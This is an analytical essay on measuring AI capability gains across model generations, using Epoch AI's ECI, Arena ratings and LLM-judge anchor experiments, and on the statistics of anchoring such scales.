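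GPT-4 held its long lead during the slow stretch. Epoch AI puts that lead at 352 days, ending when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. GPT-5 led for only 61 days, until OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-5 Pro. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and in its September 2026 data Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. GPT-4's uncertainty range runs from about 121 to 130. The first models whose whole range lies above that are o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out 18 months after GPT-4. Requiring that the ranges not overlap is a strict test, but the result suggests that "about a year" may understate how long it took for a clearly better model to appear.

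A generation's gain can be measured from the previous major version or from the best model anyone could use just before the release. The table shows both measurements for three generations.

| New model | Previous major version | Months between them | ECI gain over that version | Best model just before release | ECI gain over that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3 | 33 | about 21 | GPT-3.5 | about 7 |
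| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | 29 | 24 | o3-pro | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 | 13 | 16 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 |

The row for GPT-4 is the least certain. Epoch's public index leaves out models from before 2023, but an earlier Epoch AI analysis extended it backward. The GPT-3 figure in that analysis is for InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. InstructGPT scores 104.6, with an uncertainty range of 80 to 112, so GPT-4 could have been 14 to 46 points ahead of it. The original GPT-3 was probably weaker than InstructGPT, which would make GPT-4's gain over it larger.

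All three jumps look substantial when each model is compared with the previous major version, and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about as large as the one before it. The later gains look much smaller when each model is compared with the best one already available. GPT-4 scored seven points above a model from a year earlier, but GPT-5 led o3-pro by so little that its score falls within o3-pro's uncertainty range of 146 to 151.3. This largely explains why GPT-5 could disappoint heavy users of OpenAI's products, who had already been using o3, even though Epoch correctly showed that it was a large advance on GPT-4.

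The previous major version is the more useful baseline for a forecast over several years, because the gains from o1 and o3 were real and the forecast should count them. To judge what a particular release added, the best earlier model is clearly better. People make a mistake when they measure the jump from the previous major version and attribute all of it to a single release, as in "GPT-5 was as big as GPT-4".

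### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about 13 months after GPT-5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166 on the ECI, 16 points above GPT-5. That gain is two thirds of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took less than half the time. The previous leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 164 and had been released only days earlier. OpenAI's previous best on Lee's list, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 162.

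Three quarters of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 therefore came from the GPT-5 point releases. In the Epoch AI data from 1 September, GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 then reached 153.3 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 reached 156.5 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 158.7 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 in July. OpenAI named only GPT-6 Astra as a new generation, but its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, about four points on Lee's figures, was similar to the 3.7-point gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

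These scores have changed since. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 161.1 in the September data to 162 in Lee's analysis. Epoch also changed how it estimates the index during 2026 (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so it is safest to subtract scores only when they come from the same table. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with it, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Astra must have been above 166 by then, so its gain over GPT-5 was slightly more than 16 points. It had led alone for seven weeks at most. The leaders are now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

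The size of the gain also depends on the subject. Epoch publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. In mathematics, Lee reported a record of 170 for Astra. In software engineering, Astra scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1, the best model already on sale by that measure.

The gain from one model generation to the next varies widely by benchmark. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments and scores how efficiently it learns to solve them, the result rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. On GPQA Diamond, where the previous score was already near the maximum, it rose from 94.6% to 96.0%. The gain was also small on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where the score rose from 72.7% to 74.1% though there was much more room to improve. Anyone who repeated Epoch's procedure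 for GPT-6, favoring well-known tests on which the previous model had struggled, would probably include ARC-AGI-3, leave out GPQA, and report another large jump.

### What other version numbers added

GPT-6's results look even odder on Artificial Analysis's composite index. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. OpenAI's announcement gave more exact scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol, a gain of 0.3 points from one generation to the next.

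In early September, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were practically tied, but scores from the end of the month implied that Astra was about six points ahead. OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in Astra's family, after seven days. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Astra. The names GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had not changed, and the most likely reason for the wider gap is that the index went from version 4.1.1 at Astra's launch to 4.3.2 by October, with different tests and weights. The gain from one generation to the next on a composite index therefore depends on the index version as well as the models.

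The Sol models also show that version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a gain. GPT-6 Sol scored only a point above GPT-5.6 Sol, despite being labeled a new generation. GPT-6.1 Sol then gained four points in a week. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Someone who bought GPT-6 Astra in September because it was a generation ahead could get the same score from the cheaper Sol line ten weeks later.

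A new version number can reflect a new training run, a new price, a new way of using the model or a marketing decision. Version numbers from different companies are even harder to compare. The "5" in GPT-5 is unrelated to the "5" in Claude Fable 5, which scores about 12 points higher.

### Steps or a slope

Some people see generations as natural steps, because a large training run is a discrete event that costs a great deal and takes months, and a company learns only at the end how good the result is. GPT-4 is a clear example. It had 68 times the compute of GPT-3, was well ahead of every earlier model, and had no equal for a year. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in the same terms, as the product of "years of research and big bets". The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, calling it "a meaningful step change", and Greg Burnham of Epoch calling it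 the "end of one era, start of another". OpenAI chose those quotations, but both men work for organizations that also test its rivals' models.

The other view is that capability rises continuously and companies attach version numbers to points along the way. The evidence for this has become strong. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that had led the ECI since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier, non-reasoning models. The data ended with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra was released, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction range from 162 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, so its release date alone was enough to predict its score to within a point. GPT-5 also fell almost exactly on the line, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch used GPT-5 in the fit.

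GPT-4 fits the continuous picture less well. It was about three points above the line for non-reasoning models, which put it half a year ahead of a trend that rises six points a year. The largest single steps since then came from o1-mini, which was 6.6 points above the previous leader, and o1, which added another six. Those steps came from a change in method, and OpenAI didn't use a new GPT number for either. So the record probably does contain natural steps, but they don't line up with the version numbers.

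The line is also smooth partly because of how Epoch draws it. It tracks the best score from any company, so if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each advanced in large steps at different times, the line would still rise in small ones. A company may therefore see a large jump with its own next model while the line for the whole market rises steadily. Epoch's index combines tests that jump at different moments, which smooths the line further. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows how abrupt a change can be on one kind of task in a year when the index as a whole kept to its trend.

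The two views lead to different forecasts. If generations are steps, GPT-7's ability will depend mostly on the size of its training run, and nobody outside OpenAI can be confident about that ability before that run. If progress is continuous, the release date matters far more than the name. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 20 months, whatever the companies call the models in between. The trend could break, as it did in 2024, when progress sped up. Epoch AI's analyses differ on when that happened. The one that included data from before 2023 found a 90% speed-up in April 2024, and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons that October.

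According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that conversion, the 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be almost five doublings, or a 27-fold increase, close to the 25-fold ratio from METR's own estimates. The 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would be a bit more than three doublings, or about a ninefold increase. The ninefold figure assumes that a relationship from 2025 still holds for much stronger models, and Epoch warned that quantities people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

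Outsiders would need to know which releases came from a new training run and which from further work on an existing one to settle whether a new version number marked a real step. Companies rarely publish this. Epoch AI has a compute estimate for GPT-5 but none for the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which together brought more than half of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

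## The mathematics of pinning a scale to chosen models

GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 110 instead of 130 and left GPT-5 at 150, the gap would be 48 points from the same benchmark results. Test results and votes show only how models stand relative to one another, so people have to choose one number to fix the scale for head-to-head ratings and two for the ECI.

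### One anchor for head-to-head ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model $i$ a score $x_i$. The chance that a voter prefers model $i$ to model $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - x_j)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. Leaderboards usually multiply the scores by a constant so that they look like chess ratings. In terms of these ratings, written $R$, the formula becomes

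$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means the stronger model should win 64% of the votes. A lead of 200 points means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%, or odds of ten to one.

A program estimates the ratings by looking for the numbers that make the votes people cast most likely. Adding a constant $c$ to every rating changes no predicted vote, since $(R_i + c) - (R_j + c) = R_i - R_j$, so the new ratings explain the votes exactly as well as the old ones. More votes would not help to choose between them. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that this freedom can also make the search for the best ratings unstable.

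An anchor model fixes the constant $c$. If model $A$ is assigned a rating of 1000, then $c = 1000 - R_A$, and every other rating follows. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of human judgments on Arena, estimates ratings from 1,795,852 votes and sets gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, at 1000. Any rating on this scale can be converted into an expected result against that snapshot. For example, a model rated 1200 should score 76% against it, counting a tie as half a win.

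The 400 in the formula fixes the size of a rating point, so nobody needs to choose that size separately. Doubling all the ratings would turn a 100-point gap between two models into a 200-point gap and raise the stronger model's predicted share of votes from 64% to 76%, which would not match the actual votes.

One anchor is enough only if votes link all the models, directly or through shared opponents. If two groups of models had never met, someone could add 50 points to every model in one group without changing any prediction within either group. Each group would then need its own anchor, and scores could not be compared between groups. Arena had a much milder form of this problem in 2023, when the March snapshot of GPT-4 had no votes against models that joined after July. LMSYS listed this as one possible reason for the gap between GPT-4's two snapshots and put the older one back on the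 site to collect new votes.

A scale can be pinned without a named model by setting the average score to zero, as Ameli and colleagues do. This treats all models alike, but the average moves when a model joins. Suppose three models have ratings of −100, 0 and 100. If a fourth joins with a rating of 200, the average rises to 50, and resetting it to zero lowers the first three ratings to −150, −50 and 50. With a named anchor, a new model can change the existing ratings only if its votes change the estimates of how the existing models compare.

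The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor has one fixed strength, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. Arena originally used an Elo system like the one in chess, which gives recent votes more weight because a player's strength can change. LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, reasoning that most AI models are static, and began to rate snapshots separately so that the assumption would hold better. A named anchor can still violate the assumption if its provider replaces the model without changing the name. The fit would then blend the old and new models into one strength, and every other rating would be relative to that blend.

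### Two anchors for the ECI

The ECI starts from benchmark scores instead of votes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

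As with head-to-head ratings, adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing. But the size of a point is also free here. Take any positive number $k$ and any number $\delta$. Replace every capability $C_m$ with $kC_m + \delta$, every difficulty $D_b$ with $kD_b + \delta$, and every slope $\alpha_b$ with $\alpha_b / k$. Then

$$\frac{\alpha_b}{k}\Big[(kC_m + \delta) - (kD_b + \delta)\Big] = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

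and every expected score is the same as before. Doubling all the distances makes no difference if every slope is half as steep. This can't happen with Bradley–Terry ratings, because the formula has no slopes that could make up for the change. It is also why a lead of 100 Arena points always means the same share of votes, while a lead of 10 ECI points means a different gain on each benchmark.

The two freedoms require two choices, which need not involve AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the approach behind the ECI, sets the scale with a benchmark. It gives WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. By the formula, these correspond to WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

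Ho and colleagues suggested converting such numbers into "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" to make them easier to read. This jump is 1.05 units. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half a jump. The ECI works in the same way, but its jump is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and equals 20 points.

Epoch AI now fits the model on a raw scale where the benchmarks' difficulties add up to zero and their slopes multiply to one. These constraints give every parameter a definite value, but the values depend on which benchmarks are included. Suppose Epoch adds a benchmark that is much harder than the rest. The difficulties must still add up to zero, so all the others go down, and every model's raw capability goes down with them. Raw numbers from before and after the addition are therefore not comparable, and Epoch converts them to a scale based on two models.

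### From raw capability to ECI points

The conversion is a straight line, $\text{ECI} = a + bC$, where $C$ is a model's raw capability. Let $C_S$ be the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $C_G$ that of GPT-5. The line has to satisfy

$$a + bC_S = 130 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + bC_G = 150$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $b = 20/(C_G - C_S)$, and putting that back into the equation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives $a = 130 - bC_S$. So

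$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

The fraction is the model's position relative to the anchors. It is 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for a model that is ahead of GPT-5 by half the distance between the two anchors. If every $C$ is replaced with $kC + \delta$, then $\delta$ cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and $k$ cancels between them. The ECI therefore doesn't depend on the zero point or unit that Epoch chooses for the raw scale.

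As an invented example, suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.80, GPT-5 has 2.60 and a new model has 3.00. The two anchors are 0.80 raw units and 20 points apart, so each raw unit equals 25 points. The new model is 1.20 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its score is $130 + 1.20 \times 25 = 160$.

Now suppose Epoch refits the index with more data, and the only change is that GPT-5's raw capability rises to 2.68. The anchors are now 0.88 apart, and each raw unit equals about 22.7 points. The new model's score falls to 157.3. Other models' scores change too, as the table shows.

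| Model (invented) | Raw capability | ECI before the refit | ECI after the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.40 | 120.0 | 120.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.80 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Middling model | 2.20 | 140.0 | 139.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.60, then 2.68 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| New model | 3.00 | 160.0 | 157.3 |
| Later model | 3.40 | 170.0 | 166.4 |

The refit raised the estimated capability of GPT-5 and of no other model, but GPT-5's published score is the same in both columns. Someone who saw only those columns would probably conclude that the new model had turned out worse than people thought.

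### When the estimate of an anchor is off

On a scale with one anchor, an error in the anchor's estimate shifts all the other models by the same amount. If the votes in the *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* study had made gpt-4-0613 look 10 points stronger than it was, every other model would be rated 10 points too low. Their order and the gaps between them would not change.

With two anchors, an error can also stretch or compress the scale. Let $t$ be a model's position, the fraction in the ECI formula. Let $e_S$ and $e_G$ be the errors in the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, each as a share of the distance between them. For small errors, the model's ECI is off by about

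$$20 \times \big[(t - 1)\,e_S - t\,e_G\big]$$

If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the $t$ terms cancel and every other model's score is too low by the same number of points, just as with one anchor. Otherwise, the error depends on $t$. For the new model in the example, $t$ is 1.5, so overestimating GPT-5 by a tenth of the distance between the anchors lowers the new model's score by about 3 points (2.7 without the formula's approximation). The same error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises it by only about 1 point. For a model halfway between the anchors, either error lowers the score by about 1 point.

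The leading models are now well above both anchors, so errors in the anchors have a large effect on their scores. GPT-6 Astra's launch score of 166 puts it at $t = 1.8$. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-5 rose by a tenth of the distance between the anchors, Astra's score would fall to 162.7, and if the estimate fell by the same amount, the score would rise to 170. Epoch's trend line for the leading models would rise by about 13 or 16 points a year, respectively, instead of 14.

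The ECI scale depends on which snapshot of a model is used as an anchor. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" covers two versions, released in June and October 2024, and Ho and colleagues estimate their raw capabilities at 1.81 and 1.97. They also estimate that the leading models improve by 0.55 raw units a year. With GPT-5 at 2.65, that is about 13 ECI points a year if the anchor is the June version and 16 if it is the October one. GPT-4 would have an ECI of 125 with the June version or 119 with the October one. Epoch's published figure for GPT-4 is 126.2, so the anchor is probably the June version. The GPT-5 anchor is also ambiguous, because it could refer to either of two effort settings.

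Ratios between gaps are more reliable than the gaps themselves, because changing the anchors multiplies every gap by the same number. The choice of anchors therefore can't change the finding that the leading models have improved 2.3 times as fast since the first reasoning models as before them. Epoch AI similarly says that a change in a trend's slope is meaningful, but the slope's absolute value isn't. Celsius temperatures work the same way. A rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10, but water at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as water at 10. Likewise, a model at 160 isn't 7% more capable than one at 150.

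New data can still change the ratios. Ho and colleagues, in a fit that reached back before 2023, put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. In their fit, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compared with only 1.1 times on the ECI figures given earlier. Both fits rely on sparse data for GPT-3.

Anchors also can't show that equal steps on the scale are equally large advances. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula. On any one benchmark, a 10-point ECI gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts, about eight for ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve in which a model's score rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores,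 about the same as the S-shaped curve's 86.4%. Two curves that fit equally well can space the same models differently, and setting two models at 130 and 150 doesn't show which spacing is right.

Connecting the index to an outside measure can give its unit a meaning. Ho and colleagues matched their raw capability values $C$ to METR's time horizons and found that the horizon grows roughly as $e^{3.69C}$. With the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the anchor, 5 ECI points are 0.21 raw units, so a 5-point gain multiplies the horizon by $e^{3.69 \times 0.21}$, or about 2.2. This agrees with Epoch's rule of thumb of about one doubling. The relationship explained 85% of the variation, so it is useful for groups of models but rough for any single model.

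### Where an anchor's error bar goes

Epoch chose GPT-5's score but does not know its capability exactly, because GPT-5's results come from the same kinds of noisy tests as the other models'. That uncertainty appears in the other models' ranges instead of GPT-5's.

Epoch AI uses a Bayesian method that produces thousands of "draws" rather than a single best fit. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the test results. Epoch converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, using that draw's own values for the two anchors, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw. For every other model, Epoch publishes the average and a 90% range, which leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the values.

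The invented example can be treated as two draws, one in which GPT-5 has a raw capability of 2.60 and the new model scores 160, and another in which GPT-5 has 2.68 and the new model scores 157.3. The new model's raw capability is 3.00 in both, so the 2.7-point difference in its ECI comes entirely from uncertainty about GPT-5. If the second draw had also raised the new model by 0.08, to 3.08, its score would have been 159.1, much closer to 160. Estimates for models that took the same tests often rise and fall together in this way, which narrows the ranges.

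Arena's ratings show the same effect. On one of its leaderboards, Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, is rated 1114 ± 0.0. It has about 8,600 votes, while Mistral Large, with 8,100, has a margin of ± 7.6. Mixtral 8x7B is evidently the anchor, because no plausible number of votes would bring a margin to zero. On another Arena list, it is rated 1052 ± 6.6. Three other Mistral models are also 62 or 63 points lower on that list, so the gaps between the models are nearly the same on both. Two of the three have wider margins on the list where Mixtral 8x7B's margin is zero. Mixtral 8x22B's margin is 9.4 there and 8.0 on the other list, and Mistral Large's is 7.6 and 7.2. The third model's margin is nearly the same on both.

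If someone chooses a model's rating in advance, that rating can't vary, whichever method is used to calculate the margins of error. LMSYS used to take repeated random samples of the votes and estimate the ratings again from each sample. LMArena, the company that now runs Arena, replaced this with a direct formula, which is much faster.

Readers can misread these ranges by treating the anchor as the best-measured model on the list, or by deciding that two models are indistinguishable because their ranges overlap. Error in GPT-5's estimate could put GPT-6 Astra at 162.7 or 170, and the same error would put Claude Fable 5.1, two points behind it at launch, at 160.9 or 167.8. The ranges overlap heavily, but Astra is about 2 points ahead in both cases because the error moves both models together. Other sources of uncertainty might still reverse the order. To find out, an analyst would have to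 subtract one model's score from the other's within each draw and look at the range of the differences.

### The reference-machine problem

Computer engineers argued about named reference points long before language models existed. To summarize a computer's speed on several programs in one number, they often divided each running time by that of a reference machine and averaged the results. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that taking the ordinary average of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

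Averaging relative times can make either of two machines look slower, depending on which one is the reference. Suppose machine X takes 1 second on one program and 100 seconds on another, while machine Y takes 10 seconds on each. If X is the reference, Y's relative times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so Y looks about five times slower. If Y is the reference, X's relative times are 0.1 and 10, which have the same average, so X looks about five times slower.

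Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, so the machines tie whichever one is the reference. This always works, because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

$$\sqrt{\frac{y_1}{x_1} \times \frac{y_2}{x_2}} = \frac{\sqrt{y_1 y_2}}{\sqrt{x_1 x_2}}$$

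Changing the reference machine divides every computer's result by the same number and leaves the comparisons between them alone.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong", because users care about total time. X needs 101 seconds for both programs and Y needs 20, so Y is five times faster, yet the geometric mean rates them equal. Smith reworked one of Fleming and Wallace's examples, with three processors and two programs, and found that the processor with the best geometric mean was the slowest in total time. Smith recommended adding up the times first and then comparing the total with the reference machine's.

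Which side is right depends on whether there is a real quantity that the single number should track. Such a quantity exists for a computer running a known set of programs, and Smith's argument is convincing in that case. Nobody has agreed on one for general AI capability, so consistency may be the most people can ask of an index.

The ECI avoids the reversal between X and Y because Epoch follows the order that Smith recommended. It first combines all the results by fitting one statistical model to them, then applies the anchors at the end. The conversion to ECI points is a rising straight line, so it can't change the order of the models. If Epoch replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another model and kept the same fit, the scores could change but the models would stay in the same order. Bradley–Terry ratings avoid the reversal for a reason closer to Fleming and Wallace's. A rating is the logarithm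 of a model's strength, so subtracting the anchor's rating from every rating divides every strength by the same number.

The reversal can still happen when people do the arithmetic informally. Suppose one model scores 10% and 90% on two benchmarks and another scores 30% on both. The second model scores 3 times as much as the first on one test and a third as much on the other, an average ratio of 1.67. The first model's average ratio to the second is also 1.67. Either developer could truthfully advertise a model that is "67% better on average" than its rival. The two models have equal geometric means, although the first averages 50% across the two tests and the second averages 30%.

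Anchoring a scale consistently does not make the underlying comparison fair. Smith could weight each program by how often people ran it, but a benchmark's weight in the ECI depends partly on how its makers packaged it. Ho and colleagues pointed out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, their fit would count it roughly twice, even though the questions and answers were the same.

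## Experiments that swap the anchor or the data around it

Epoch AI could swap an ECI anchor without changing the order of the models. Other evaluations score each model by its win rate against the anchor, with a judge comparing their answers to the same prompts. Each model is compared only with the anchor, so changing the anchor changes every comparison and possibly the order of the models.

Evaluators compare models with a single anchor to save money. Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no list of right answers, so evaluators often ask another language model to judge which of two answers is better. If the judge compares every pair of models, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so 750 prompts require 173,250 comparisons. Comparing each model with one anchor takes about a tenth as many. Two popular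 tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a single anchor.

### Twenty-two anchors on the same prompts

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor to find out how much the anchor matters. The prompts came from Arena-Hard-v2.0 and consisted of 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing requests. Five open-weight models served as judges. Each judge also compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons across the five judges.

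For each anchor, this gave a ranking to check against two others: the same judge's all-pairs ranking, and the ranking by human voters on Arena in September 2025. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

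The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and it also determines the number of reversed pairs. A comparison is informative if it helps distinguish two models.

| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Reversed pairs, out of 231 | Agreement with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
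| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 9 | 0.486 | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.913 | 10 | 0.495 | 61.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, was the best anchor, as its ranking agreed most closely with the all-pairs ranking. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. Using o3 as the anchor put four times as many pairs in the wrong order as using Gemma did.

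Agreement with human voters was much lower for every anchor. It ranged from 0.324 for o3 to 0.581 for Qwen3 32B, another open-weight model, so the rankings agreed with voters on about 66% and 79% of pairs. The paper reports the gap between the best and worst anchors as 0.19 in its text but 0.26 in its table. Even the all-pairs ranking scored only about 0.5 against the voters, barely above the anchors' average of 0.48. Most of the disagreement with voters therefore came from the judge's preferences, which changing the anchor cannot correct.

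In this experiment, the choice of anchor affected agreement with voters about as much as the choice of judge, though evaluators usually choose the judge more carefully. Averaged over all 22 anchors, agreement ranged from 0.343 for the weakest judge to 0.510 for the best. Changing only the anchor shifted agreement by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge.

### Why middling models make better anchors

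Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that anchors from the middle of the all-pairs ranking produced rankings that agreed with it best, while anchors from either end did worst. Yet people often choose a very strong model as a gold standard or a weak one as a baseline.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this happens. Suppose two models have ratings of 1400 and 1500. Against an anchor rated 1000, they should win 91% and 95% of the time. Against an anchor rated 1450, they should win 43% and 57%. The difference in win rate is 4 percentage points with the first anchor and 14 with the second. Win rates near 100% vary less by chance, which offsets part of the loss, but telling the two models apart with the weaker anchor would still take about four times as many prompts.

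Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the loss directly. They called a prompt informative for a pair of models if the judge gave the two models different verdicts against the anchor. If both lose to the anchor by the same margin, the prompt gives no evidence about which one is better. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and only 45% of comparisons were informative when it was the anchor. The share was highest with o3 Mini as the anchor, at 61%.

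These shares have a ceiling when the judge reports only who won. If a fraction $q$ of the models beat the anchor on a prompt, the fraction of model pairs with different verdicts is about $2q(1-q)$, which reaches its maximum of one half when half of the models win. The experiment could exceed 50% because its judges also reported whether each win was clear or slight.

The evidence against using the strongest model as the anchor is solid. o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges, measured by agreement with both the all-pairs ranking and human voters. The evidence against weak models is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick did badly with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but scored 0.922 with GPT-OSS 120B, above average for that judge. In a smaller replication on AlpacaEval, with 11 models and 805 prompts, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, an old model that was probably among the weakest. It reversed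 11 of 55 pairs, while the two best anchors reversed one each.

No single model was the best anchor everywhere. Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor with DeepSeek-V3 but ranked near the bottom with GPT-OSS 20B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested running a small trial first. With ten prompts and at least eight models, the estimated share of informative comparisons correlated above 0.91 with the share on the full set. They also recommended publishing that share with the results, and skipping the anchor for three models or fewer, because comparing every pair then takes no more comparisons than using an anchor.

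### How many prompts a comparison needs

The share of informative comparisons determines how many prompts an evaluator needs to tell two models apart. Suppose the better model gets the better verdict on a fraction $p$ of the informative prompts. The number of informative prompts needed is

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the better model wins 55% of the informative prompts, $N$ is 617. Dividing by the informative share gives the total number of prompts needed, which is 1,012 for an anchor like o3 Mini and 1,372 for o3. Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, which is too few in either case. If the better model wins 60%, $N$ falls to 153, and 341 prompts are enough even with o3.

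A statistical test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. In simulations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, such a test needed 930 prompts for the 55% case with a typical anchor, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test. Arena-Hard has fewer than 930 prompts, so a narrow lead on it may well be due to chance, whichever model is the anchor.

Lost prompts don't fully explain why o3 did so badly. With 750 prompts, the formula gives a smallest detectable edge of about 6 percentage points with o3 Mini as the anchor and 7 with o3, yet o3 reversed over three times as many pairs. o3's agreement with human voters also stayed far below the average anchor's as the number of prompts grew. The ranking may depend heavily on the minority of prompts where o3 gave a poor answer. That would let a model gain places by being good at whatever o3 was bad at.

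### Transitivity and the fate of old scores

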